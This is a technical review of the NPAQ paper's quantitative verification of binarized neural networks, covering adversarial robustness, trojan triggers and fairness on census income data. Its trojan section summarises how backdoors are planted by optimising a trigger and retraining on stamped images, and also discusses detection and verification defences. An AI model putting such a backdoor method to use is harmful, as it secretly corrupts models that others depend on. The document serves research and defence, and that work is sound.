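Baluta and colleagues describe their result in two ways that seem to conflict. When they introduce the application, they write that the hardened networks are less robust than the plain ones, and that such analysis can help refute claims that BNNs are "intrinsically more robust". When they report the numbers, they write that the estimates confirm that plain BNNs are more robust than hardened ones. They cite Galloway and colleagues both times.

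The 16 comparisons are all between one BNN and another, so they are evidence about how adversarial training compares with ordinary training, not about intrinsic robustness, which is a comparison between BNNs and full-precision networks. NPAQ's test bed has no full-precision networks, and its encoding wouldn't handle one. If anything, a BNN that does well without special training is mild evidence for intrinsic robustness.

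The plain networks misclassify between 10% and 16% of the pictures within two flips, which is hard to call robust, so the word "refute" could be defended if the claim is read in absolute terms. But without a full-precision network of the same shape, tested on the same images, nobody can tell whether 10% is high or low for this task.

Galloway and colleagues reported that BNNs were more robust than full-precision networks against some attacks and, at worst, roughly on par with them, which is a weaker claim than intrinsic superiority. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used a yes/no verifier to make the comparison needed to test intrinsic superiority. They trained BNNs and real-valued networks of the same architectures and checked how often a solver could prove that an image had no adversarial input nearby. The two types were comparable in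 most cases, which points to parity.

Even for the claim about training, accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly, while the count is the share of an image's neighbours that are adversarial. A good attacker will succeed on an image with a single adversarial neighbour, but that image adds almost nothing to the average count. Adversarial training targets the changes an attacker would choose, while the count weights every pair of pixels equally. A defence could therefore work against attackers without lowering the count.

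### What a factor of 1.8 can rank

At NPAQ's default tolerance, estimates for two networks with the same true count can differ by a factor of up to 3.24. The largest gap in the table between a plain network and a hardened version of it is a factor of about 1.86 (961 against 518, for ARCH3). The guarantee therefore doesn't establish which network has the higher true count in any of the 16 comparisons.

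The estimates are consistent with all 20 networks being equally robust. If every network had a true average of 700, the error bound would allow estimates from 389 to 1,260, and those in the table range from 431 to 1,249.

This still assumes that every count falls within the bound. With δ = 0.2, up to about 6 of the 30 counts behind each average can be expected to fall outside it, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far outside. In an extreme case, a single image with 100 adversarial neighbours and an estimate of 4,000 would raise the average by 130, which is more than the gap in 7 of the 16 comparisons. By a union bound (adding up the chances of failure), a δ of about 0.0003 per count would be enough for all 600 counts in the table to be within the factor with 80% probability.

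Baluta and colleagues can fairly reply that the observed error is far smaller than the bound. Their counts for three income formulae barely changed when they tightened the tolerance. Earlier tests of the counter also support this. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the original ApproxMC with an exact counter on 95 problems and found an error of about 4%, where the guarantee allowed 75%. In *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), the second version of the program stayed within its tolerance on every problem with a known count, and its typical error was 2.1%, where 80% was allowed. Averaging 30 separate counts should also cancel some of the errors.

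If NPAQ's errors were that small, most of the table's ordering would stand, since the narrowest gap (619 against 664) is about 7%. The direction of the result would also look firmer. At a tolerance of 0.1, two counts can be told apart if they differ by a factor of more than 1.21. If the estimates stayed the same, 9 of the 16 comparisons would meet that threshold, and the plain network does better in all 9. A hardened network does better in five comparisons, each time by a factor of 1.21 or less.

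The reply is convincing only to the extent that BNN formulae behave like the older test problems, which predate NPAQ and so can't include its formulae. Rerunning a formula with different settings checks whether the counter's results are consistent, but it would miss an error common to all settings. For at least one network in *BDD4BNN*, the error exceeded even the factor of 1.8, since NPAQ's average within two flips was 875 and the exact average was 1,806.

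### The evidence that a ranking would need

Exact counts are easy to get because a computer can run the networks published with *NPAQ* on every picture within two flips of a test image. The 30 test images give 151,530 pictures per network, or about 3 million for all 20 networks, which should take minutes. Using all 10,000 test images would mean about 50 million pictures per network, which is still manageable and would remove the doubt about whether 30 images are typical. The method needs no formula, so it also works for full-precision networks and could be used to test the intrinsic claim directly.

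Exact counts would be enough to rank these particular networks, but ranking the defences requires more training runs. Under the fresh-image defence, ARCH1 went from 615 adversarial inputs at epoch 1 to 960 at epoch 5. That increase, a factor of 1.56, is larger than the gap between the plain and hardened networks in 12 of the 16 comparisons. If four more epochs of the same training can change a network this much, a different random start might too. Several runs per architecture and defence would show whether the difference between defences is larger than the difference between runs.

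The comparison also lacks a control for training time. The hardened networks trained on adversarial images, but they also trained for up to five more epochs than the plain ones, and ARCH1's accuracy rose from 76% to between 82% and 84%. The higher counts could come from the adversarial images or from the longer training. Retraining each plain network for the same number of epochs on unmodified images and counting again would separate the two effects.

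## How often a planted trigger works across all possible images

In a trojan, or backdoor, attack, someone alters a network so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but outputs a chosen class whenever a particular pattern is present. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving network that an attacker downloads, retrains to make a U-turn whenever a special sign stands at the roadside, and republishes. Tests on roads without the sign would not reveal the change.

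Attackers usually measure a trigger's success by stamping it on each image in a test set and counting how many the network assigns to the target class. Baluta and colleagues wanted to know whether the trigger also works outside the test set, so they used NPAQ to estimate how many of all possible images with the trigger would be assigned to that class.

### Moving the attack to binary weights

The original attack needs only the network itself. The attacker picks the pixels that the trigger will occupy and an internal neuron that those pixels strongly influence, then uses gradient descent to find pixel values that make the neuron's activation as high as possible. In a face-recognition example, the activation rises from 0.1 to 10. Companies rarely publish their training images, so the attacker makes substitutes by starting from an average of many faces and adjusting the pixels until the network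 confidently classifies the image as a particular person. The attacker repeats this for every person the network can recognize, then retrains the layers after the chosen neuron on two copies of each image, a plain one with its own label and a stamped one with the target label. The trigger then activates the neuron, which causes the network to output the target class.

Liu and colleagues tested planted triggers in networks for five applications, including face, speech and age recognition. When inputs were stamped with the trigger, the networks assigned the target class to 96.58% of those from their original data and 97.15% of those from other sources. The error rate on ordinary inputs rose by 2.35 percentage points on average.

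The attack normally chooses a neuron by the size of its incoming weights, but in a BNN every weight has size 1, so Baluta and colleagues picked neurons at random from the internal layers. They used gradient descent to find a trigger that maximized those neurons' outputs. They assumed that the attacker has 10,000 benign images instead of using substitute ones. They then retrained each network to give the target class for stamped images and the correct class for plain ones. They don't say which 10,000 images they used. The MNIST test set has that many, and if they used it, the test-set success rates below partly measure how well the networks learned their training data.

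A trigger has less influence on a neuron in a BNN, because the neuron outputs only +1 or −1 and can't jump from 0.1 to 10. This trigger also fixes only 4 of the 100 pixels. In the first hidden layer, those four pixels add between −4 and +4 to a neuron's sum, while the other 96 add between −96 and +96, with a standard deviation of about 10 on random images. Changing the four pixels from the worst setting to the best therefore changes a given neuron's output on at most about a third of random images. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with arbitrary logos, which made poor triggers because they moved most neurons only slightly. Choosing BNN neurons at random may also have weakened the trigger.

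Baluta and colleagues trojaned each architecture separately for five target classes (the digits 0, 1, 4, 5 and 9) and saved each of the 20 networks after 1, 10 and 30 epochs of retraining.

### Property P2

The property for trojans, P2, holds for an image x when

x[j] = t[j] for every pixel j in M, and y = l_attack.

M is the set of trigger pixels, t gives their values, y is the network's output and l_attack is the target class. There is no reference image and no limit on pixel flips. Fixing four pixels of a 100-pixel binary image leaves 2⁹⁶ possible images (about 8 × 10²⁸).

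Yes/no verification adds almost nothing here. It can check whether any image with the trigger gets the target class, or whether every such image does, but the test results are already enough to answer both questions. In all 60 snapshots, between 8% and 84% of the stamped test images got the target class, so some images with the trigger get it and some don't. The answers would almost certainly be the same for a network that nobody had tampered with.

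A defender who doesn't know the trigger faces a harder yes/no question, which is whether any trigger forces the target class on all inputs. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that, for networks with ordinary ReLU neurons and trigger pixels that take values from a finite list, this problem is complete for a complexity class one level above that of robustness checking. Unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can always solve it with a manageable number of calls to a robustness verifier. Even a perfect solver would miss the trojans in NPAQ's test bed, because none of the 20 triggers works on every digit. The most successful snapshot gave the target class for 83% of stamped test images, so it has a serious backdoor that doesn't meet Wurm's definition.

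### Shares and test-set success

In each cell of the published results, the first figure is NPAQ's estimate of the share of all images with the trigger that get the target class, and the second is the percentage of test images with the trigger that do. A dash marks a timeout.

| Network, target class | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1, 0 | 39.06 / 50.75 | 13.67 / 72.90 | 5.76 / 68.47 |
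| ARCH1, 1 | 42.97 / 43.49 | 70.31 / 74.20 | 42.97 / 67.63 |
| ARCH1, 4 | 9.77 / 66.80 | 19.14 / 83.18 | 2.69 / 69.99 |
| ARCH1, 5 | 27.73 / 58.35 | 25.78 / 53.30 | 7.42 / 39.77 |
| ARCH1, 9 | 2.29 / 53.67 | 12.11 / 61.85 | 0.19 / 77.70 |
| ARCH2, 0 | 1.51 / 27.98 | 1.46 / 48.30 | 9.38 / 59.36 |
| ARCH2, 1 | 2.34 / 30.37 | 13.28 / 40.57 | 8.59 / 51.40 |
| ARCH2, 4 | 1.07 / 38.54 | 0.21 / 27.41 | 0.59 / 37.45 |
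| ARCH2, 5 | 28.91 / 26.66 | 12.70 / 50.24 | 9.38 / 54.90 |
| ARCH2, 9 | 0.15 / 36.39 | 0.38 / 41.81 | 0.44 / 42.99 |
| ARCH3, 0 | 18.36 / 26.91 | 25.00 / 71.85 | 8.40 / 76.30 |
| ARCH3, 1 | 4.79 / 15.23 | 34.38 / 50.57 | 21.48 / 60.33 |
| ARCH3, 4 | 7.81 / 33.89 | 11.33 / 67.30 | 4.79 / 62.77 |
| ARCH3, 5 | 26.56 / 63.11 | 19.92 / 71.92 | 18.75 / 79.23 |
| ARCH3, 9 | 6.84 / 26.51 | 3.32 / 29.12 | 1.15 / 46.51 |
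| ARCH4, 0 | – / 10.40 | 3.32 / 36.89 | 4.88 / 60.14 |
| ARCH4, 1 | – / 8.57 | – / 54.39 | 0.87 / 78.10 |
| ARCH4, 4 | – / 9.95 | 1.44 / 62.46 | 0.82 / 82.47 |
| ARCH4, 5 | 19.92 / 8.83 | 13.67 / 8.44 | 25.39 / 11.96 |
| ARCH4, 9 | – / 19.64 | 7.03 / 58.39 | 1.44 / 74.83 |

A trigger's success rate on test images often differs greatly from its success rate across all possible images. ARCH1 with target 9 at epoch 30 predicts the target class for 77.70% of test images stamped with the trigger, but for only 0.19% of all possible images containing it. For ARCH4 with target 4 at epoch 30, the figures are 82.47% and 0.82%. The two rates are sometimes close, as for ARCH1 with target 1 at epoch 10 (74.20% and 70.31%).

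In 45 of the 55 finished counts, the trigger's success rate on the test set is more than 1.8 times its estimated success rate across all possible images, a gap too large for the counter's tolerance to explain. Most gaps between networks in the robustness tables were within the tolerance, so these trojan results are among the best supported that NPAQ produced.

The two measures also change differently during retraining. Among the 16 of 20 networks for which NPAQ finished all three snapshots, average test-set success rose from 38% at epoch 1 to 53% at epoch 10 and 57% at epoch 30. The average share of all possible images on which the trigger worked rose from 15% to 17%, then fell to 10%.

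Baluta and colleagues compare the two measures by picking the best snapshot of each network. The snapshot with the highest share also had the highest test-set success in 10 of 20 cases. Picking one of the three snapshots at random would match in about 7, so the share is a poor guide to test-set success, only a little better than chance. The 10-of-20 figure is much less reliable than the gaps themselves. For ARCH4 with target 1, only one count finished, so a match there means little. The guarantee can establish an order between two shares only if they differ by more than a factor of 3.24, and the best share beats the second best by that much in only two of the 16 networks with all three counts.

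The shares also look coarse. They are fractions such as 45/64 (70.31%) and 50/128 (39.06%), which suggests that ApproxMC scaled each one up from a count of a few dozen images. Estimates this coarse can distinguish 0.19% from 77.70%, but they make it hard to tell whether 27.73% is higher than 25.78%.

### What the network does with static

The network has to put every image in some class, including images that look like static, so it may have put many of them in the target class before anyone attacked it. Even if it puts a large share of images with the trigger in that class, this doesn't show that the trojan worked.

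The three-input example used the original network's count as a baseline, but the MNIST results have no baseline. Baluta and colleagues report the share for the trojaned network with the trigger present, but not for the original network with the same trigger or for the trojaned network without the trigger.

Without those controls, the numbers are hard to interpret. For example, the trojaned ARCH4 network with target 4 gives class 4 to 0.82% of images with the trigger. If the original network gave class 4 to 0.05% of these images, the trojan made that class about 16 times as common. If the original network gave class 4 to 5% of them, the trojan made that class rarer, even though the trojan worked on 82% of stamped digits.

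As a crude baseline, a network unaffected by the trigger would give each class 10% on average, because the ten classes' shares must add up to 100%. The 55 published shares average 12.8%, which is roughly what one would see if the triggers had no effect on static. That doesn't prove they had none, since only five of the ten classes were targets and the original networks may have rarely assigned images to those five.

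The shares also depend heavily on the target class, even though the attack procedure was the same each time. They average 24% for target 1 and 20% for target 5, but 12% for target 0, 5% for target 4 and 3% for target 9. Different triggers could account for some of this, but I expect the networks simply assign random noise to some classes more often than others.

ARCH4 with target 5 is the clearest case. About 9% of MNIST test digits are 5s, so a network that ignored the trigger would output 5 for about 9% of stamped test images. The three snapshots output 5 for 8.83%, 8.44% and 11.96% of them, so the trojan had hardly any effect. Yet their shares across all possible stamped images were 19.92%, 13.67% and 25.39%, higher than for most of the trojans that worked. The most likely explanation is that ARCH4 assigns about a fifth of all static to class 5 regardless of the trigger. Three other ARCH4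 networks (targets 0, 1 and 4) were also near their baselines at epoch 1, so their shares could have served as rough controls, but NPAQ timed out on all three.

Planting a trojan may also change how a network responds to noise that contains no trigger. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, fed random numbers into the final block of more than 6,000 backdoored networks and over 700 clean ones. The backdoored networks tended to concentrate their responses on the target class, while the clean ones spread theirs more evenly. A detector based on this difference caught 99.03% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. They attribute the difference to the backdoor enlarging or distorting the region that the network assigns to the target class.

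If the same happened in NPAQ's networks, some of each share would come from static that the networks assign to the target class with or without the trigger. The evidence doesn't transfer directly, because Yu and colleagues bypassed most of the network and didn't study the tiny BNNs that NPAQ can handle. The fall in the average share between epochs 10 and 30 is also evidence against this effect. Counting the images that go to the target class without the trigger would settle the question. For shares of several percent, running the networks on a few thousand random images would work nearly as well.

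### Failing on inputs that no attacker would use

In the preprint, Baluta and colleagues conclude only that a trojan's effectiveness differs significantly between out-of-distribution inputs and the test set. In the published paper, they also claim that, for networks where the two measures lead to different choices of snapshot, an attack that aims to maximize the number of inputs classified as the target class "will fail on most inputs out-of-distribution" that contain the trigger.

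Taken literally, this claim is true of nearly every network in the table, since 54 of the 55 shares are below 50%. But it doesn't follow from the disagreement over snapshots, because two measures can rank snapshots differently even when both are high.

The bigger problem is that the count weights all images equally, so "most inputs" need not include anything close to an MNIST digit. Stamping the trigger on all 70,000 MNIST digits and adding every image within five pixel flips of the results gives at most 4.5 × 10¹² images, fewer than one in 10¹⁶ of those that contain the trigger. A trojan could work on all of them or none without visibly changing the share. The share and the test-set success rate are therefore measured on almost entirely separate sets of images, and a low share is no evidence that the trigger would fail on a new person's handwriting.

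The out-of-distribution inputs that matter to an attacker include digits from another source, smudged scans and badly cropped pictures. Liu and colleagues tested similar inputs by stamping the trigger on data from outside the original training sets, and the attack worked about as well as on the original data.

The share is the right measure if the attacker's goal is, as Baluta and colleagues define it, to maximize the number of images with the trigger that get the target class. But it is hard to think of an attacker with that goal, because someone who can submit static to the network doesn't need a trojan. They can try random images until one gets the class they want, which takes about 700 attempts on average even at the lowest share in the table, 0.15%.

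A more useful count would combine P1 and P2. It would fix the trigger pixels, let up to two of the other 96 pixels differ from a real test digit, and include every resulting image that the network assigns to the target class. There are 4,657 such images per digit, few enough to run through the network directly. The result would show whether the trigger still works when a scanner gets a pixel or two wrong, and the same count on the original network would serve as the control.

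### Bounding a trigger's success on real images

Later work on verifying backdoors has mostly considered only real images. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) tries to prove that no trigger of a given size, anywhere in the image, reaches a given success rate on the test set. This is closer to what someone who downloads a network wants to know, because they have no idea what the trigger might be.

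Their method tests small random sets of images. Suppose some trigger works on 90% of images. It then works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so at least 59% of such sets have a trigger that works on every image. If a verifier proves that clearly more than 41% of the sets have no such trigger, no trigger with a 90% success rate exists. A statistical test determines when the verifier has checked enough sets, so the conclusion has a small chance of error (1% in their example).

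To check one set of images, the verifier treats the trigger pixels as unknown values between 0 and 1 and calculates bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds rule out the target class for even one image, no trigger works on the whole set. The bounds are wider than the network's true output range, so the check is sometimes inconclusive. When it is, an optimizer searches for an actual trigger.

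Pham and Sun tried this on 51 networks trained on clean MNIST images, with 3 × 3 triggers. For 455 of the 510 pairs of network and target class, they proved that no trigger could work on all of the first 100 test images, leaving out those that the network got wrong or already put in the target class. Proving a bound on the success rate took far longer, and they tried it on six of the networks. With a threshold of 90% and sets of five images, they ruled out a successful trigger for all ten target classes in three networks and for nine in a fourth. At 80%, the method timed out more often.

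In one clean network, their optimizer found triggers for classes 2 and 5 with success rates of at least 80%, although nobody had planted any. High test-set success therefore doesn't prove that an attacker planted a trigger. To tell, one needs the original network's success rate, the control that NPAQ lacks. They also left out images that the network already put in the target class. Baluta and colleagues don't mention doing so, and including those images probably adds up to about ten points to NPAQ's test-set figures.

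By this standard, the trojans in NPAQ's test bed are weak. Only two of the 60 snapshots reached 80% on the test set and none reached 90%, so a verifier with a 90% threshold could correctly clear all 60 snapshots if it checked only the planted trigger. Pham and Sun planted triggers in 45 small real-valued networks by poisoning a fifth of the training data. Of these, 33 passed 80%, and Pham and Sun's optimizer recovered the white-square trigger in all 33. Liu and colleagues reported a success rate of about 97%. The lower rates for BNNs could come from the binary weights, the randomly chosen neurons, the tiny images or the four-pixel trigger, and Baluta and colleagues didn't train a full-precision network that would separate these causes.

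Scale is still the main obstacle. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* studies the related problem of a single small change that fools a network on many images, and treats verification over a whole dataset as infeasible.

The method in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) instead finds the worst single change for each batch of images and averages the results. The average is a lower bound on accuracy, because an attacker who can choose a new change for every batch does at least as much damage as one limited to a single change. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), formal verification can prove that a backdoor is absent within a bounded set of inputs but doesn't yet scale to large networks with many branches. Wurm's hardness result suggests that searching over triggers will still take a lot of computation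 in the worst case.

For networks as small as NPAQ's, a defender can measure the success rate of every possible four-pixel trigger on a set of real digits without using the verifier. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four pixels out of 100 and 16 ways to colour them, so about 63 million possible triggers. Trying each one on 100 digits takes about 6 billion runs of a very small network, which is a modest job for one computer. Doing the same for the original network would show whether the planted trigger stands out from those that work by accident.

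## Income predictions that change with sex, race or marital status

Baluta and colleagues imagine a company that trains a network on public data to recommend salaries for new hires and wants to know how often it would offer a man more than a woman with the same record. As a test, they trained one network of each shape on the Adult census data and counted how often the predicted income changed with sex, race or marital status.

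### Two copies of one network

The first copy of the network in the formula reads a record x₁ and predicts y₁, and the second reads x₂ and predicts y₂. A prediction is 1 (high) for an income over $50,000 and 0 (low) otherwise. Let S be the set of input bits that encode the sensitive attribute, and let s₁ and s₂ be two of its values, such as female and male. All three fairness properties require that

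x₁[i] = s₁[i] and x₂[i] = s₂[i] for every bit i in S, and x₁[i] = x₂[i] for every other bit.

Each property then adds a condition on the predictions:

- P3: y₁ = y₂, so the predictions agree.
- P4: y₂ − y₁ > 0, so the prediction rises when s₂ replaces s₁.
- P5: y₂ − y₁ < 0, so the prediction falls.

Because x₁ determines x₂, each solution is a pair of records that differ in a single attribute, and the region is the set of all such pairs.

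Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, have an example small enough to count by hand. It is a network with ordinary real-valued weights that decides whether to hire an applicant, given an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and sex g (0 for a woman, 1 for a man). It hires the applicant when

0.2 · max(0, 2s + 0.5g + 1.2e) − max(0, −0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e) > 0.

There are 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. The network hires 28 of the 30 women, rejecting only the two who scored 1 and have four or five years of experience. It hires 22 of the 30 men, rejecting all six who scored 1 and the two who scored 2 and have four or five years of experience. Changing an applicant's sex from female to male leaves the decision the same for 24 pairs (80%) and changes it from hire to reject for the other 6 (20%). A yes/no verifier would report only that the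 network isn't fair, since a single pair with different decisions is enough.

### Individual and group fairness

P3 expresses a form of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive the same decision. Here "similar" means identical in everything but one attribute. Group fairness instead compares how often different groups receive a favourable decision in some population. Its best-known measure, demographic parity, uses the ratio

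P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group)

and requires it to be at least some threshold γ. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, give 0.8 as a common choice. A variant counts only qualified people in both groups, so that differences in qualifications don't affect the ratio.

The ratio of men's to women's hiring rates depends on who applies. If one applicant of every kind applies, the hiring network hires men at 22/28, or 79%, of the rate for women, just under the usual 80% threshold. If nobody with a score below 3 applies, it hires everyone and the ratio is 1.

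Boetius and colleagues object that a designer can satisfy the individual notion trivially by withholding the attribute from the network. A network that never reads sex gives both records in every pair the same prediction, so it would score 100% on P3. It could still treat men and women very differently, because other attributes carry the same information, such as the relationship attribute in the Adult data, which has the values "husband" and "wife". Boetius and colleagues cite earlier work in which withholding the attribute was not enough for fairness and could even be harmful, and they conclude that the individual notion is insufficient.

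The objection is a good one, but group measures can also miss a dependence on sex. If every valid record is equally likely, the difference between the rates of high predictions for men and women is the share of pairs where changing the sex from female to male raises the prediction, minus the share where it lowers it. If the prediction rises for 10% of pairs and falls for another 10%, the two groups have equal rates and the network satisfies demographic parity, although a fifth of its predictions depend on sex. P4 and P5 would reveal this.

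### Twelve comparisons

NPAQ finished all 36 fairness formulae within the time limit. Each cell lists the percentage of pairs for which the prediction stays the same, rises and falls:

| Change | ARCH1 | ARCH2 | ARCH3 | ARCH4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 89.22 / 0.00 / 10.78 | 76.59 / 4.09 / 20.07 | 72.50 / 4.37 / 21.93 | 81.79 / 3.81 / 13.75 |
| Female to male | 89.17 / 9.13 / 2.07 | 74.94 / 18.69 / 6.58 | 80.04 / 9.34 / 12.11 | 83.86 / 5.84 / 10.19 |
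| White to black | 84.87 / 5.57 / 9.16 | 79.82 / 14.34 / 8.63 | 78.23 / 6.24 / 18.58 | 82.21 / 5.84 / 10.35 |

The predictions agree for 72.50% to 89.22% of pairs, with an average of 81.1%, so changing one attribute changes the prediction for about 19% of pairs. Six of the 12 agreement shares are below 81%, as are the averages for two of the four networks (77.1% for ARCH2 and 76.9% for ARCH3). Baluta and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that most of their models have a "fairness score" of less than 81%. ARCH1, which has a single hidden layer, has the highest agreement for all three attributes.

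A yes/no verifier would find that all four networks violate individual fairness for every attribute. Counting also shows how often this happens and which value each network favours, which varies between networks. In ARCH1, changing female to male raises the prediction for 9.13% of pairs and lowers it for 2.07%. In ARCH4, the deepest and largest network, the same change raises the prediction for 5.84% and lowers it for 10.19%. ARCH2 favours men, as ARCH1 does, and ARCH3 favours women. ARCH2 predicts a high income more often when race is set to black, while the other three do so more often when it is set to white.

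Group measures would largely miss ARCH3's dependence on sex. About a fifth of its predictions change with sex, yet if all records were equally likely, its rate of high-income predictions would be only 2.8 percentage points lower for men than for women.

The reversals are surprising because all four networks learned from the same data, in which men are nearly three times as likely as women to earn over $50,000. One possible explanation is that marital status and relationship account for most of that difference, so the sex bit adds little. Another is that the networks' predictions are erratic on the strange records that make up most of the region. As with robustness, a second training run might reverse the result.

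Under NPAQ's guarantee, the estimates for a rise and a fall must differ by more than a factor of 3.24 to support a conclusion about which is more common. They do for marital status in all four networks and for sex in ARCH1, but not in the other seven comparisons. The reliability of the reversal between ARCH1 and ARCH4 therefore depends on the counter's actual accuracy, which can be checked using the fairness results.

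### Shares that should add up to 100%

Every pair of records satisfies exactly one of P3, P4 and P5. Baluta and colleagues counted the three separately, so if the counts were exact, the shares in each cell would add up to 100%. They actually add up to the following:

| Change | ARCH1 | ARCH2 | ARCH3 | ARCH4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 100.00 | 100.75 | 98.80 | 99.35 |
| Female to male | 100.37 | 100.21 | 101.49 | 99.89 |
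| White to black | 99.60 | 102.79 | 103.05 | 98.40 |

The totals range from 98.40% to 103.05% and typically differ from 100% by about 1.4 percentage points. The guarantee allows much larger errors. If the true agreement share is 81%, the estimate could fall anywhere from 45% to 146%, and a value near either end would shift the total by tens of points.

This check can also catch an error that affects every run. For example, if the counter always doubled its answers, the three shares would add up to 200%. The check can't catch a mistake in translating the network into a formula, because any network divides the pairs into these three groups and the shares would still add up to 100%.

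Checking the totals also tests large shares much better than small ones. For marital status in ARCH2, the prediction rises for an estimated 4.09% of pairs. If that estimate were wrong by the full factor of 1.8, the total would change by at most 3.3 points, which is about the size of the error in the worst total in the table.

The rerun at tighter tolerances used the three formulae for a rise in ARCH2, including the one behind this 4.09%. The default tolerance gave the highest count for all three attributes, but only 3% to 9% higher than the tightest tolerance, which took 26 times as long for marital status.

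Even without assuming that the errors are small, the guarantee gives a tighter bound on agreement when applied to the small counts of changed predictions. For marital status in ARCH1, applying it directly to the estimated agreement of 89.22% allows a true value as low as 49.6%. But the prediction changes for an estimated 10.78% of pairs, and 1.8 times that is 19.4%. If the estimated counts for a rise and a fall are both within a factor of 1.8 of the true counts, the true agreement is at least 80.6%.

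### Whether divorce raises or lowers the prediction

Baluta and colleagues write that changing "Married" to "Divorced" moves the predicted income from low to high in all four networks. The table shows the opposite if its symbols mean the same thing for every attribute. It marks the three shares "=", ">" and "<", and for marital status the "<" share is larger than the ">" share in every network.

The definitions of the properties don't resolve this. The published paper defines P4 as a rise in the prediction, but the preprint defines it as a fall, with the first record getting the high prediction and the second the low one. The table is identical in both versions.

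Baluta and colleagues write that ARCH1 is more likely to predict a higher income for a man (9.13%) than for a woman (2.07%). The 9.13% is the share marked ">" for a change from female to male, so ">" means that the predicted income rises. Their remarks on race also fit this reading.

The reruns provide independent evidence. Baluta and colleagues describe these counts as cases where the predicted income changes from at most $50,000 to more than $50,000, and they give the natural logarithm of each. If N is the number of valid records, there are N/2 pairs for sex. According to the *NPAQ* project page, race has five categories and marital status has seven, so there are N/5 and N/7 pairs for those. Dividing each count by the ">" share for ARCH2 gives the number of pairs, from which N follows:

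| Attribute | Logarithm of count | Count | ">" share | Implied N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 41.91 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 18.69% | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Race | 40.73 | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 14.34% | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Marital status | 39.13 | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ | 4.09% | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |

All three attributes give the same N, as they should. With the "<" shares, the three values of N would differ by a factor of up to 14. The counts of rises therefore correspond to the ">" shares for marital status as well. Going from married to divorced mostly lowers the predicted income. In ARCH2, it lowers the prediction for 20.07% of pairs and raises it for 4.09%.

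The sentence about divorce is probably a slip. The same passage contains another slip, listing ARCH2 both as the network that favours black people and as one of the three that don't. The corrected direction also makes more sense, because married people in the Adult data are several times as likely as divorced people to earn over $50,000.

The 0.00% for ARCH1 may mean that NPAQ proved no pair exists for which changing married to divorced raises the prediction, or that it found a share that rounds to zero. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairs for marital status, so a share below 0.005% could still include up to about 10¹⁴ pairs. Baluta and colleagues say that NPAQ reports when a robustness or trojan formula has no solutions, but they don't say whether this happened here. The total of 100.00% doesn't settle this, since a tiny share would leave it unchanged.

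A SAT solver could settle this, and the formula should be among those that Baluta and colleagues released for ARCH1, ARCH2 and ARCH3. A proven zero would matter because it would hold for every record and therefore for every population, while the other shares in the table depend on how one weights the records.

### Records that describe nobody

These shares are percentages of equally weighted pairs of coded records, although Baluta and colleagues call them percentages of "individuals". There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ valid records, while the Adult data contain 48,842.

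Most valid records describe people who are unlikely to exist. About 90% of the people in the Adult data were born in the United States, but if each of the roughly 40 countries listed has its own code, only about one valid record in 40 describes someone born in the United States.

Some records contradict themselves, and changing one attribute while keeping the rest creates more of them. For example, changing the sex from male to female in a record whose relationship is "husband" gives a female husband, which the Adult data almost never contains. "Husband" and "wife" are two of the six relationship values, so a third of the pairs for sex include a female husband or a male wife. Likewise, a third of the pairs for marital status include a divorced husband or a divorced wife.

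The largest share of pairs with different predictions is 25.06% for sex (ARCH2) and 27.50% for marital status (ARCH3). Both are less than a third, so all of the changes could in principle come from pairs that include a contradictory record, though that is unlikely. Baluta and colleagues already add constraints that exclude meaningless codes, so they could exclude these pairs the same way and recount.

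One could find the rate among real people by running each network twice on every record in the Adult data, once unchanged and once with the sex changed. This takes seconds for networks of this size. The result could be much higher or lower than the count. Changing the sex would still create some contradictory records, such as the female husbands, but the other attributes would occur as often as they do in the data.

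### Starting from a population

*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) proposes checking the fairness of a decision-making program against a population model, a probability distribution over the people it will make decisions about, instead of a dataset. It describes a scenario in which a government agency publishes such a model, for example from census data, and organizations have to measure the fairness of their algorithms against it.

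*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool for checking the fairness of a decision-making program. FairSquare writes the program and the population model as a single formula over real numbers, so that the people who receive a given decision form a region. It then repeatedly finds boxes inside the region and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the chance of that decision. Doing the same for the people outside the region gives an upper bound. FairSquare stops when the bounds are close enough to determine whether the fairness ratio is above the threshold.

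The FairSquare evaluation used 13 programs that predict income: decision trees, linear classifiers and very small neural networks. A program counted as fair if it predicted a high income for women at more than 85% of the rate for men. The tests drew on three population models based on the same income data. One treated all attributes as independent, and the other two used Bayesian networks, which let attributes depend on one another.

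FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 combinations within its time limits and found 21 of them fair and 11 unfair. Every program it solved with independent attributes was fair. With the first Bayesian network, 6 of the 11 solved programs were unfair, and with the second, 5 of 10. Several of the unfair programs were decision trees that do not use sex. Those trees would have perfect agreement under P3, an example of the problem Boetius and colleagues object to.

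NPAQ's uniform count also treats the attributes as independent, except that it excludes invalid codes. It can therefore detect only the effect of sex, race or marital status itself, not the effect of other attributes correlated with it.

Albarghouthi and colleagues also changed two of the unfair programs to favour women. In one, a decision tree, they gave each low decision for a woman a 15% chance of becoming high. Both programs then passed under all three population models, and their accuracy fell from 79% to 76% and from 79% to 78%.

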